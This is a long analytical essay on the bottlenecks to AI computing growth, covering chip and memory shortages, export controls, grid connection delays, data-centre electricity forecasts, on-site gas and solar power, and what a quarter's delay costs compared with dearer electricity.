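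TSMC has not said how large the wafer shortage is. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for the most advanced wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the true figure was higher, Wei said only that the gap was "very big". 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC said in October it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei, however, said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC kept building, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

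### Dearer memory for everyone else

Memory makers have let prices rise much further than TSMC has. Switching production to AI memory leaves them less capacity for ordinary memory. Analysts were already warning in October 2025 of a long rise in memory prices, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025).

The rise since then shows up in SK Hynix's accounts. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 104.6 trillion won, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reported that operating profit was 80% of revenue, up from 47% the year before. The company had expected its DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20% in 2026. If its total output grew by 20% to 30%, its average price per unit of memory rose to about 3.3 to 3.6 times its level a year earlier. This estimate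 is rough because revenue includes flash storage as well as DRAM, and part of the increase reflects a shift towards more expensive products. But only a very large shift could explain most of a threefold rise, so ordinary memory has almost certainly become much more expensive.

Makers of phones, laptops and other consumer goods have to pay these prices or use less memory. TSMC said in July and October that rising component prices were hurting consumer and price-sensitive markets. Weaker phone sales would eventually free some wafers for AI, so a memory shortage can help ease a shortage of logic chips.

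Long-term contracts limit how much memory these other buyers can win back, because they can compete only for the supply that isn't already committed. SK Hynix's contracts usually run for five years, require deposits and let the price move within an agreed range. This gives a large AI customer a guaranteed supply and some protection against further price rises.

### How export controls redirect supply

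Export controls change who gets chips and components without adding to the supply. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, which had been a major buyer. Chinese companies stocked up before the rules took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to them that month. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, these were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, in a quarter when global HBM sales were about $7.5 billion. The share of supply going to buyers other than the four US designers then fell from 36% to 15% in one quarter.

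Epoch AI attributes Nvidia's growing share of HBM to the controls and to the larger memory of Nvidia's new chips. Its figures also show roughly how much the controls can have contributed. The four designers spent $19.4 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024. World sales grew by $17 billion, and the other $2.4 billion came from a fall in everyone else's purchases, from $5.9 billion to $3.5 billion.

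That comparison may understate the effect, because Chinese demand would probably have grown without the controls. If other buyers had kept their one-third share of the market, they would have bought about $11.5 billion of HBM in 2025, $8 billion more than they did. On that assumption, the controls redirected at most a quarter of the HBM that the four designers bought. The true share is probably lower, since Nvidia could have outbid some Chinese buyers even without the controls.

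Export controls can also waste scarce components. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which left 600,000 to 700,000 of them without buyers. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably because it hoped to be allowed to sell them in China. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so that stock held enough memory for about 340,000 B300s at a time when memory was the scarcest component.

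A newer US rule applies to chips that are already running. Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the owners stop serving Chinese customers, they can rent the same chips to others. That would make more computing power available to US developers without increasing the world's total. The rule is two weeks old, so its effect on rents and supply isn't yet known.

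### Can capacity catch up?

One reason to expect chip supply to catch up is that TSMC eased an acute packaging shortage within about a year. Manufacturers are now expanding at every stage. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction and expects its yearly capacity for 2-nanometre wafers to more than double in 2027. It says its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year. SK Hynix plans to spend significantly more on new capacity in 2027 than in 2026.

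Some of today's demand may also not be real. Wei said in July that he believed every customer's forecast individually, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several cloud companies each plan to win the same business, their combined orders exceed what the market needs. TSMC therefore discounts the forecasts before it builds. SK Hynix is also hedging, by constructing factory buildings earlier than planned but opening clean rooms in stages and installing tools only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Memory makers have overbuilt many times before, and memory prices collapsed each time.

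Forecasts of when the shortage will end keep moving later. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, it expected memory to stay short through 2030. The two forecasts are not quite comparable because the later one covers all memory, but the expected end of the shortage moved back about three years. Packaging became short again even though TSMC expanded faster than analysts had assumed.

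Chipmaking tools may also become a limit. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described equipment supply as tight. ASML plans to make more extreme ultraviolet machines, but the increase is for 2028. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, but some of the extra money buys no extra capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave higher tool prices as one of the two main reasons for the increase.

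Chip makers also have little reason to end the shortage quickly. SK Hynix earns an 80% margin while memory is scarce, and customers who expect shortages until 2030 are more likely to sign five-year contracts, so its forecasts deserve some scepticism. TSMC has less reason to exaggerate, because it would be left with empty fabs if its forecasts proved too high.

Manufacturers could probably meet today's demand within two or three years. New packaging lines take about a year to build, and many of the fabs they need are already under construction. Whether the shortage lasts longer depends mainly on how much more customers order in the meantime. Fabs take longer to build than most other things AI companies need, but chip supply is not necessarily the binding constraint every year.

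TSMC thinks chips are now the binding constraint. It has sent teams to inspect American data-centre sites and their power supply, to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. In October it reported that the cloud companies were well prepared, and that demand for chips exceeded supply even after allowing for limits on power and finance. Nadella said nearly the opposite about Microsoft a year earlier. Both could be right, since the sites TSMC checked are not necessarily the ones Microsoft was waiting for, and conditions may have changed over the year.

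SK Hynix's forecasts for 2027 are consistent with TSMC's checks. The company expects cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60% and their secured power capacity to more than double. If so, these companies are securing power faster than they are raising the budgets that pay for chips. But secured power can include contracts for grid connections and power plants not yet built, and some of it may arrive later than the chips.

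## Why electricity arrives late

A developer can build a data centre in one to three years, but in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. This gap is the main reason electricity holds back AI. People call it a power shortage, but they use the same term for three other problems that need different remedies.

### Four problems with one name

AI is not close to pushing the world's yearly electricity demand beyond what power plants can generate. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 3% of the total, and to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand until then.

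A shortage of generation at peak hours is more likely. Demand is highest for a few hours on very hot or very cold days, and a grid needs enough plants for those hours even if some stand idle most of the year. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay plants to be available at those times. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's demand forecast for the 2028–29 delivery year rose by roughly 2 gigawatts, largely because of data centres, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply. The paper's model suggests one reason for the weak response. Each new plant lowers the market price of electricity, so a company that already owns plants may lose more on those than it earns from the new one. The company also has to commit money years before it knows how many of the promised data centres will be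 built.

An area can be short of electricity even when power plants elsewhere have spare capacity, because the transmission lines into it are full. Data centres cluster, so this problem affects them more than national averages suggest. Virginia is the only US state where they use over 20% of the electricity today, and *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) projects that their share there will reach 39% to 57% by 2030.

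Finally, a single site may wait years for its connection while the grid company studies the request, approves it and builds a substation. Such delays caused at least part of Microsoft's shortage of powered buildings in late 2025, so more power plants would not have solved it.

### From the power plant to the rack

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage and travels along transmission lines to a substation near the data centre, where large transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, the equipment that connects circuits and cuts off faulty ones, passes the electricity on to the building. Inside, batteries supply power during short interruptions, and smaller transformers and converters lower the voltage in stages to the level the chips use.

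Most of the long waits occur outside the data center. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole path electricity takes from the grid to the chip, and the table lists its estimate of construction time alongside other current estimates.

| Step | Current wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine for a new power plant | about 5 years; 5 to 7 years | IEA; Crosier and colleagues |
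| Grid connection, in many jurisdictions | 5 to 10 years | IEA |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
| Construction of the data centre | 1.5 to 3 years | Song and colleagues |

These waits partly overlap, so they can't simply be added up. A developer can order transformers while the grid company is still studying the request, and the slowest step then determines when the site is connected. Which step is slowest depends on the place. According to figures Song and colleagues collected, the time from planning to connection is about 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, London and Frankfurt, 5 in Atlanta, 2.5 in Dallas and 2 in Mumbai.

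Connection takes so long because each large request needs its own engineering study. The grid operator checks whether existing lines and substations could carry the site's maximum demand during the annual peak. If they could not, new equipment must be built, which requires land, permits and an environmental assessment. Permit approval has no standard duration, and a project may need separate permits for the power plant, the line and the data centre. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers also roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

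If the wait for power stayed the same length, it would delay growth without slowing it, as with the time needed to install chips. But the electricity industry has had little warning of AI's demand. A Virginia data centre that received power this year after a seven-year wait would have applied in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Few people were then planning for sites that draw as much power as a city.

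### How much electricity data centres will use

The most detailed US estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) projects that data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, up from 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7%, in 2024. The 11.8% is the central case in a full range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The widely quoted figure of 4.4% for 2023, which appears in RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab*, comes from the laboratory's previous report. The new report revises earlier years slightly downwards.

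The laboratory builds its estimate up from equipment:

yearly electricity = servers in use × average power per server × hours in a year × PUE

It does the same for storage and networking. The laboratory takes annual server shipments from market researchers and assumes that an AI server stays in use for five years. It then changes one assumption at a time. The 2030 total falls to 578 terawatt-hours with 15% fewer AI chips, and to 590 with a four-year server life. It rises to 782 if the utilisation of inference servers increases from 20% to 30% and their idle power from 20% to 30% of the rated maximum. Of the changes tested, the one to utilisation and idle power therefore affects the total more than the one to the number of chips.

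The percentage is less reliable than the number of terawatt-hours, because it also depends on how much everyone else uses. The laboratory took its 2030 total from a North American Electric Reliability Corporation forecast, which implies that other uses will grow by 24% in six years. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that all US consumption, including data centres, will rise by only a little over 420 terawatt-hours in five years. That growth implies a smaller total, of which 649 terawatt-hours would be about 14%.

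EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, counts data centres instead of servers, including those operating, under construction or announced in each state. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) estimates that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. The ranges overlap almost completely even though the methods are very different, which is mildly reassuring.

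| Estimate | Area | Main input | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | United States | server shipments | 649 TWh (521 to 843), or 11.8% (9.5% to 15.3%) |
| EPRI, 2026 | United States | existing, unfinished and announced sites | 9% to 17% |
| IEA, April 2026 | world | server shipments | about 950 TWh, or about 3% |

The IEA's world estimate is probably too low. Its central case has companies adding around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year by 2030. Recent growth implies that chip designers will sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. If a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.15 million H100e, this year's chips would need nearly 29 gigawatts. Servers without networking would account for about 25 gigawatts of that, already more than the IEA expects four years from now. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production could support at most about the same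 amount each year through 2027. My figures would be too high if Google's and Amazon's chips need less power per H100e than Nvidia's, but the difference would have to be large to close the gap.

Grid companies have to plan for power as well as energy. Over a year, 649 terawatt-hours is an average of 74 gigawatts. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about half of the connection capacity they request, because they keep spare equipment and fill up gradually. On that assumption, the US would need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030. Half is a rough figure, though. EPRI found that the very large sites it examined used 75% on average, and at that rate 99 gigawatts would be enough.

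### Why the announced totals are too high

Requests for connections have grown much faster than any of these estimates. In December 2024, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large users for 63 gigawatts, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 the total had passed 230 gigawatts, while the state's record peak demand was then 85 gigawatts. If data centres still make up three-quarters of the total, they account for about 170 gigawatts in Texas alone, more than the Berkeley estimate for the whole country in 2030. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

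Many of these projects will never be built. A developer that wants one data centre can apply in several places and build wherever it can get power first, and each grid company counts the full request. Where operators serve applicants in order of arrival, developers have a reason to apply early, even without land or a customer. Some applicants are speculators. Developers of real projects also tend to request more power than they will use.

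Grid operators therefore discount the requests in their forecasts, by varying amounts. In 2025 ERCOT forecast 33 gigawatts of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centres by 2031. A more recent projection, which Crosier and colleagues take from the Texas Tribune, puts Texas's peak demand at 175 gigawatts by 2032, nearly double the current record.

Estimates of a national shortfall are even less reliable. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that US data centres would be roughly 45 gigawatts short of power by 2028. A shortfall is the difference between forecast demand and forecast supply, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. Just assuming 75% utilisation instead of 50% changes the Berkeley figure for 2030 by 49 gigawatts.

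Several operators now favour projects that are ready to build. Britain adopted such a rule in 2025, and Germany and Texas followed in 2026. Others ask for larger deposits or look for duplicate applications. These reforms stop serious projects from waiting behind speculative ones, but they don't add power lines or plants.

### Gas turbines on site

A data centre with its own power plant can start running before it is connected to the grid. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites research by the firm Cleanview showing that about a third of planned US data centres intend to generate their own power, mostly from gas. The largest project so far to rely mainly on its own generators, in Tennessee, installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. It scaled them down once a 150-megawatt grid connection and a 150-megawatt battery were ready.

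Most of the other projects are still plans. The IEA used satellites to track 50 gigawatts of proposed on-site plants. In February 2026, three-quarters of that capacity showed no sign of construction, and about 5% was complete or nearly complete, the same share as a year earlier. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, which would serve only 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand.

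A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines needs spare capacity. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but a single gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. Suppose a site needs 1 gigawatt from 50-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time, and that they fail independently. If it installs only the 20 turbines it needs, all of them will be available at once just 36% of the time. To have at least 20 available 99.999% of the time, it must install 28, or 1.4 gigawatts. With 300-megawatt turbines, it needs four running and must install nine, or 2.7 gigawatts. The IEA estimates that a 1-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts or more. Spare turbines do not protect the site if its only gas pipeline fails.

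On-site plants also compete for scarce turbines. US buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total. That implies worldwide orders of about 130 gigawatts, more than twice the 50 to 60 gigawatts that the leading manufacturers can make in a year. Data centres did not cause most of this rush. Only about a tenth of the US orders were clearly meant to power them directly, though utilities ordered more in states where data centres are growing fast. A developer that buys a large turbine to avoid waiting for a grid connection may wait about as long for the turbine.

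### Aircraft engines, fuel cells and solar power

Smaller machines are one way to avoid that queue. Aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, reach full output about five minutes after starting. Because each unit is small, a site needs less spare capacity. However, small turbines cost more per kilowatt than large ones, and they need the same gas supply and air-pollution permits. Large piston engines have similar advantages and limits.

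Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They are quieter and cleaner than turbines, so some developers choose them where rules on noise and air pollution are strict. Fuel cells that run on natural gas still need a pipeline.

Solar panels with batteries need neither a turbine nor a pipeline, but they take up a lot of space. If panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, a site that uses a steady gigawatt needs at least 4 gigawatts of panels, covering very roughly 100 square kilometres. Batteries would have to store some 15 gigawatt-hours to last the night, and more to get through cloudy days. Most developers of solar-powered sites will therefore want gas or a grid connection as well. Crosier and colleagues call renewable projects the fastest way to add capacity, but note that permits, politics and local opposition can delay them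 for years.

### Rapid swings in demand

AI makes on-site generation harder because its power demand can change very quickly. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA cites a training block that went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. An aeroderivative turbine can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 50-megawatt unit would need almost a minute to match that increase.

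Such swings can disturb the voltage for other customers on the grid. Some grid operators limit how fast a large user may change its demand. Alberta's limit is 10 megawatts a minute, according to Song and colleagues. At that rate, the quarter-second jump would take well over two minutes.

Developers manage the swings in demand by storing energy close to the chips. Capacitors cover changes that last thousandths of a second, and batteries cover longer ones. Software can also keep chips busy with useless calculations during pauses, which steadies demand but wastes electricity. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Engineers can solve the problem of swings, but this requires more equipment, and nearly all factories for the most common type of grid battery are in China.

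### Using less at the right moment

Flexible demand could let data centres connect to the grid sooner, without new power plants. Grid operators normally assume that a new data centre will draw its maximum during the busiest hour of the year. If its operator agrees to cut back during peak hours, existing plants can often supply it the rest of the time.

A 2025 Duke University study estimated that the US could add 76 gigawatts of new demand in this way, about 10% of the national peak, if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, or cutting back partly for longer. The Berkeley figures imply that average US data-centre demand will grow by 52 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, so flexibility could in theory make room for all of that growth.

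In practice, there will be room for less than the full 76 gigawatts. That capacity is spread across the country, while developers want to build in particular places where the local lines may be full. A training run can save its progress and pause, but a data centre that answers chatbot users has to shift the work to another region or switch to batteries or backup generators. Idle chips are also expensive, although losing 22 hours a year is worth it for a connection that comes years earlier.

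The rules for connecting to the grid may be the larger obstacle. Song and colleagues compared nine grid operators in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that six already offered connections that let the operator reduce a customer's supply when the grid is busy. The other three, including PJM, were planning or discussing them.

### Local opposition

Residents can stop a project even if it has electricity and funding. Opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by the IEA. A utility authority near Detroit suspended the water supply to one data centre for 12 months in 2026.

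On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Data centres were already controversial in these places, so the votes are a poor guide to national opinion. The results will probably delay some projects and push others elsewhere, but a few dozen towns cannot do much to limit the national total.

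The complaint about bills has some basis. Crosier and colleagues cite an estimate by PJM's market watchdog that data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028 caused 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction. The effect on wholesale electricity prices has been smaller so far. An analysis cited by Song and colleagues estimates that data centres raised these prices by 2% to 6% across the US between 2021 and 2025, and by more near large clusters. On-site gas plants reduce demand on the grid and let developers avoid the connection queue, but their noise and exhaust may increase resistance from nearby residents.

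### Europe and China

Europe's grid delays are at least as long as America's, and developers there have fewer ways to avoid them. When Song and colleagues wrote, the Dutch and Danish grid operators had stopped accepting new applications. Since January 2026 the Netherlands has given priority to homes, hospitals, schools and defence. Ireland now requires large new data centres to bring their own generation on site or nearby, but gas costs about three times as much in Europe as in the US. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. A project that applies in Frankfurt today would be connected at the end of that period.

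China is adding electricity much faster than the US. Its demand will grow by 5.5% in 2026, against close to 2% in the US, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). China uses more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so that growth is about 550 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The US adds about 80 terawatt-hours. A power industry that builds on China's scale every year can fit in new data centres more easily, though some sites may still wait for a connection. China's data centres still get much of their power from coal. Chinese officials have warned of building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled a large number of projects. Because US export controls restrict access to the best chips, extra accelerators would probably help Chinese AI more than extra electricity.

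## What a delay costs compared with expensive electricity

Developers who can't wait for the grid can often pay more to get electricity sooner. If they can always do this, a power shortage delays AI and makes it more expensive but doesn't cap its growth. Many people doubt that they always can. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing.

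In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit AI before chip manufacturing did. In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Their article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which publishes its writers' opinions and not necessarily the organisation's.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, argues that although American power generation has not grown for decades, this does not show that supply cannot grow, because demand had not grown either. It adds that companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too, from gas turbines, solar panels or grid capacity freed by cutting use at peak times. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing its own turbines.

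The argument needs four premises:

1. Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.
2. Going without running chips costs far more than expensive electricity does.
3. Some sources of power arrive sooner than a grid connection.
4. Suppliers can build those sources in the quantity AI needs.

The two premises about cost are mostly arithmetic, and they hold comfortably. The premise about quantity is much less certain.

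### Electricity's share of the bill

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need a power system of about 131 megawatts, or 1.31 kilowatts per chip with cooling. (This is below the 1.6 kilowatts or more given earlier, which started from the chip's power rating and added networking and other equipment.) At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

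- electricity: 1.31 kilowatts × $0.10 ≈ $0.13 per GPU-hour
- rental value: $2.40 per GPU-hour
- electricity as a share of rent: about 5.5%

Even 13 cents is a little high, because 1.31 kilowatts is the peak and average use is lower. At 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost 15% of the rent. The price would have to reach $1.83, about 18 times the starting figure, for electricity to cost as much as the rent.

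Rent includes the owner's profit, so electricity makes up a larger share of cost than of rent. Epoch AI modelled a 1-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 racks and put its total cost at $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. With the model's grid price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71%, electricity makes up about $590,000 of that, or 7%. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the share at 10% to 15%.

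Rabobank also estimates that on-site power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 from the grid. A developer that switched from the cheapest grid power to the most expensive on-site power would pay 83% more for electricity. That would raise the total cost of computing by about 6% if electricity made up 7% of that cost, and by about 12% if it made up 15%.

### What a lost quarter costs

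A gigawatt supports about 763,000 chips at 1.31 kilowatts each. At $2.40 per chip-hour, they would earn $4.0 billion in a quarter (2,190 hours). Their electricity would cost about $220 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Losing one quarter therefore costs about as much as paying double for electricity for four and a half years.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says each quarter's delay of a 1-gigawatt site loses about $10 billion in revenue, according to 刘亚南 (2026) in *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Newer chips can account for the whole gap. At the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour, a megawatt of B200s earns about $40 million a year, so a gigawatt earns about $10 billion a quarter. Huang may have reached his figure another way, and Nvidia benefits when customers hurry.

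A company that sells the output of its own models may lose even more. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, write for the research firm SemiAnalysis that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from such sales. That is far above the average for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. They already used about 3.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if Anthropic's chips do as much per watt as OpenAI's, so their revenue was at most $34 billion a year per gigawatt. Their average is lower partly because research takes up much of their computing.

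| Basis for the estimate | Revenue from 1 gigawatt per quarter |
|---|---|
| H100s at $2.40 an hour | $4.0 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, average | at most $8.5 billion |
| B200s at $9.52 an hour | $10.0 billion |
| Huang | about $10 billion |
| Holbrook and colleagues | up to $25 billion |

These figures are revenue, but a developer that has not yet bought its chips loses only the profit. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of GB200 racks costs about $2.1 billion a quarter to own and run. Subtracting that reduces the loss at B200 rents from $10 billion to $7.9 billion. Customers on long contracts often pay less than the current rate, and at half that rate the loss would be $2.9 billion.

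Even at $2.9 billion a quarter, a delay is expensive compared with a power plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, so it pays for itself if it lets the data center open a little over five months sooner.

### Pricing speed into electricity

Newkirk and colleagues turned this reasoning into a single price for comparing a slow, cheap source with a fast, expensive one. They applied it to 4,317 locations across the contiguous United States. At each, they designed four power systems for a training centre with 100,000 H100s and required each system to meet the full load in 99% of hours.

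Two of the systems use solar panels and batteries, one distributing direct current (DC) and the other alternating current (AC). Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, while the grid and most data centres distribute AC. The DC system needs no inverters and wastes less electricity in conversion, which makes it 18% cheaper on average than the AC version. The remaining two systems are an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and a grid connection.

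The calculation has two steps. The first puts a price on the chips' idle time before the power arrives:

value of lost compute in a year = idle hours × number of GPUs × rental price per GPU-hour

The second adds this to the usual formula for the lifetime cost of energy:

speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(capital cost + operating cost + value of lost compute) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [energy delivered ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

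Here t is the year and r is the discount rate, 7% in the main case. The exponent discounts each year's costs and energy from the middle of that year. The result is a price per kilowatt-hour.

Leaving 100,000 chips without power for a year costs $2.1 billion, at $2.40 per chip per hour. Spread over the electricity the site will use in 25 years, with later years discounted, that adds very roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few differences in electricity prices are that large. One is in Texas, where DC solar in the Permian Basin costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial grid power in the east of the state costs less than 6. Solar would have to be available about a year sooner than grid power to make up that difference.

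| Power system | Time to build or connect | Cheapest in | Cheapest in, if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 84.9% of locations | 55.6% |
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | none | none |
| Off-grid gas | 4 years | almost none | 35.2% |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, by state | about 15% | 9.2% |

The grid is generally the cheapest option when the value of lost compute is left out. Including that value leaves the grid cheapest mainly where its electricity is cheap and connection is quick, as in Georgia and East Texas, or where sunlight is poor and the queue is short, as in Maine. Newkirk and colleagues also calculated the value of a GPU-hour at which DC solar and the grid would cost the same. The median is $1.61, ranging from below $1 in the sunniest regions to above $4 in the cloudiest.

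Solar power can cost very different amounts at sites with similar average sunshine, because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over the year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

### How far to trust the 85%

The 85% is a share of places on the map, not of data centres, so an empty stretch of Nevada desert counts as much as a site in northern Virginia.

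The two-year construction time matters most. It comes from an earlier study and from industry experts, since nobody has yet completed an off-grid solar site of this size. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get the land without delay, and they acknowledge that some of the protective equipment for DC systems is not yet on sale. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the electronics behind panels and batteries may supply too little current during a short circuit to trip the breakers. They allow only 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, while engines and turbines supply five to ten times theirs. Extra machines can supply the missing current, but they add to the cost. If problems like these delayed a solar site by a year, it would lose about 20 cents of its advantage.

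The nearest working example is in Sparks, Nevada, where the cloud company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data centre on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, but it has the grid as backup, and a 131-megawatt site would be far larger.

This kind of power suits training better than it suits most other computing. Training draws nearly constant power for months, needs no users nearby and can stop for 1% of the year, or 88 hours. Newkirk and colleagues find that raising availability from 90% to 99% saves about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in lost compute, but that in every location, going from 99% to 99.9% costs more than it saves. Accepting 99% would help gas sites too. The 1-gigawatt site described earlier would need 24 turbines of 50 megawatts each instead of 28.

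Using H100s at $2.40 makes the case for speed look weaker than it is, because newer chips earn more per watt. Counting the whole rent as lost makes it look stronger. If a developer has not yet bought its chips and loses only the profit, at $2.40 it needs a 67% margin before DC solar beats the grid in the median location. The profit on B200s is well above the equivalent threshold at current rents and roughly equal to it at half those rents.

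Finally, the study leaves out piston engines and fuel cells, and these are what many developers now buy.

### The rush to buy

On-site power has gone from an exception to a common plan within a year. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that every major AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power. By September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues had counted binding orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter. They expected about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment to be running on such plants by the end of the year.

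Makers of large turbines have no free delivery slots before 2030. AI developers face less competition for engines, because utilities rarely want them. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, over 2.1 gigawatts in total, to power 1.4 gigawatts of computing. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Fuel cells can arrive even faster, in as little as 90 days according to Rabobank.

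Grid power has also lost some of its price advantage. SemiAnalysis reports that developers who want a large connection now often have to post big deposits or commit to paying for power whether they use it or not, and many utilities pay no penalty for connecting them late.

If a site needs 1.5 gigawatts of generators for each gigawatt it uses, the 75 gigawatts on order would support 50 gigawatts of use. The chips sold worldwide in 2026 need about 33 gigawatts, including cooling, so the orders would cover a year and a half of chip production at this year's rate. That would be a significant amount if the plants get built, but the IEA expected only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, in a forecast published before many of these orders. SemiAnalysis sells its order data and has promoted on-site gas for a year, but binding orders are better evidence than announcements.

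### Bidding for the same turbine

Much work remains between ordering generating equipment and having a working plant. The site also needs transformers and switchgear, and data centres already buy much of the same equipment for their own buildings. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that American data-centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Engine plants need few of the specialised welders that large gas plants need, but they do need electricians, as does the data centre next door.

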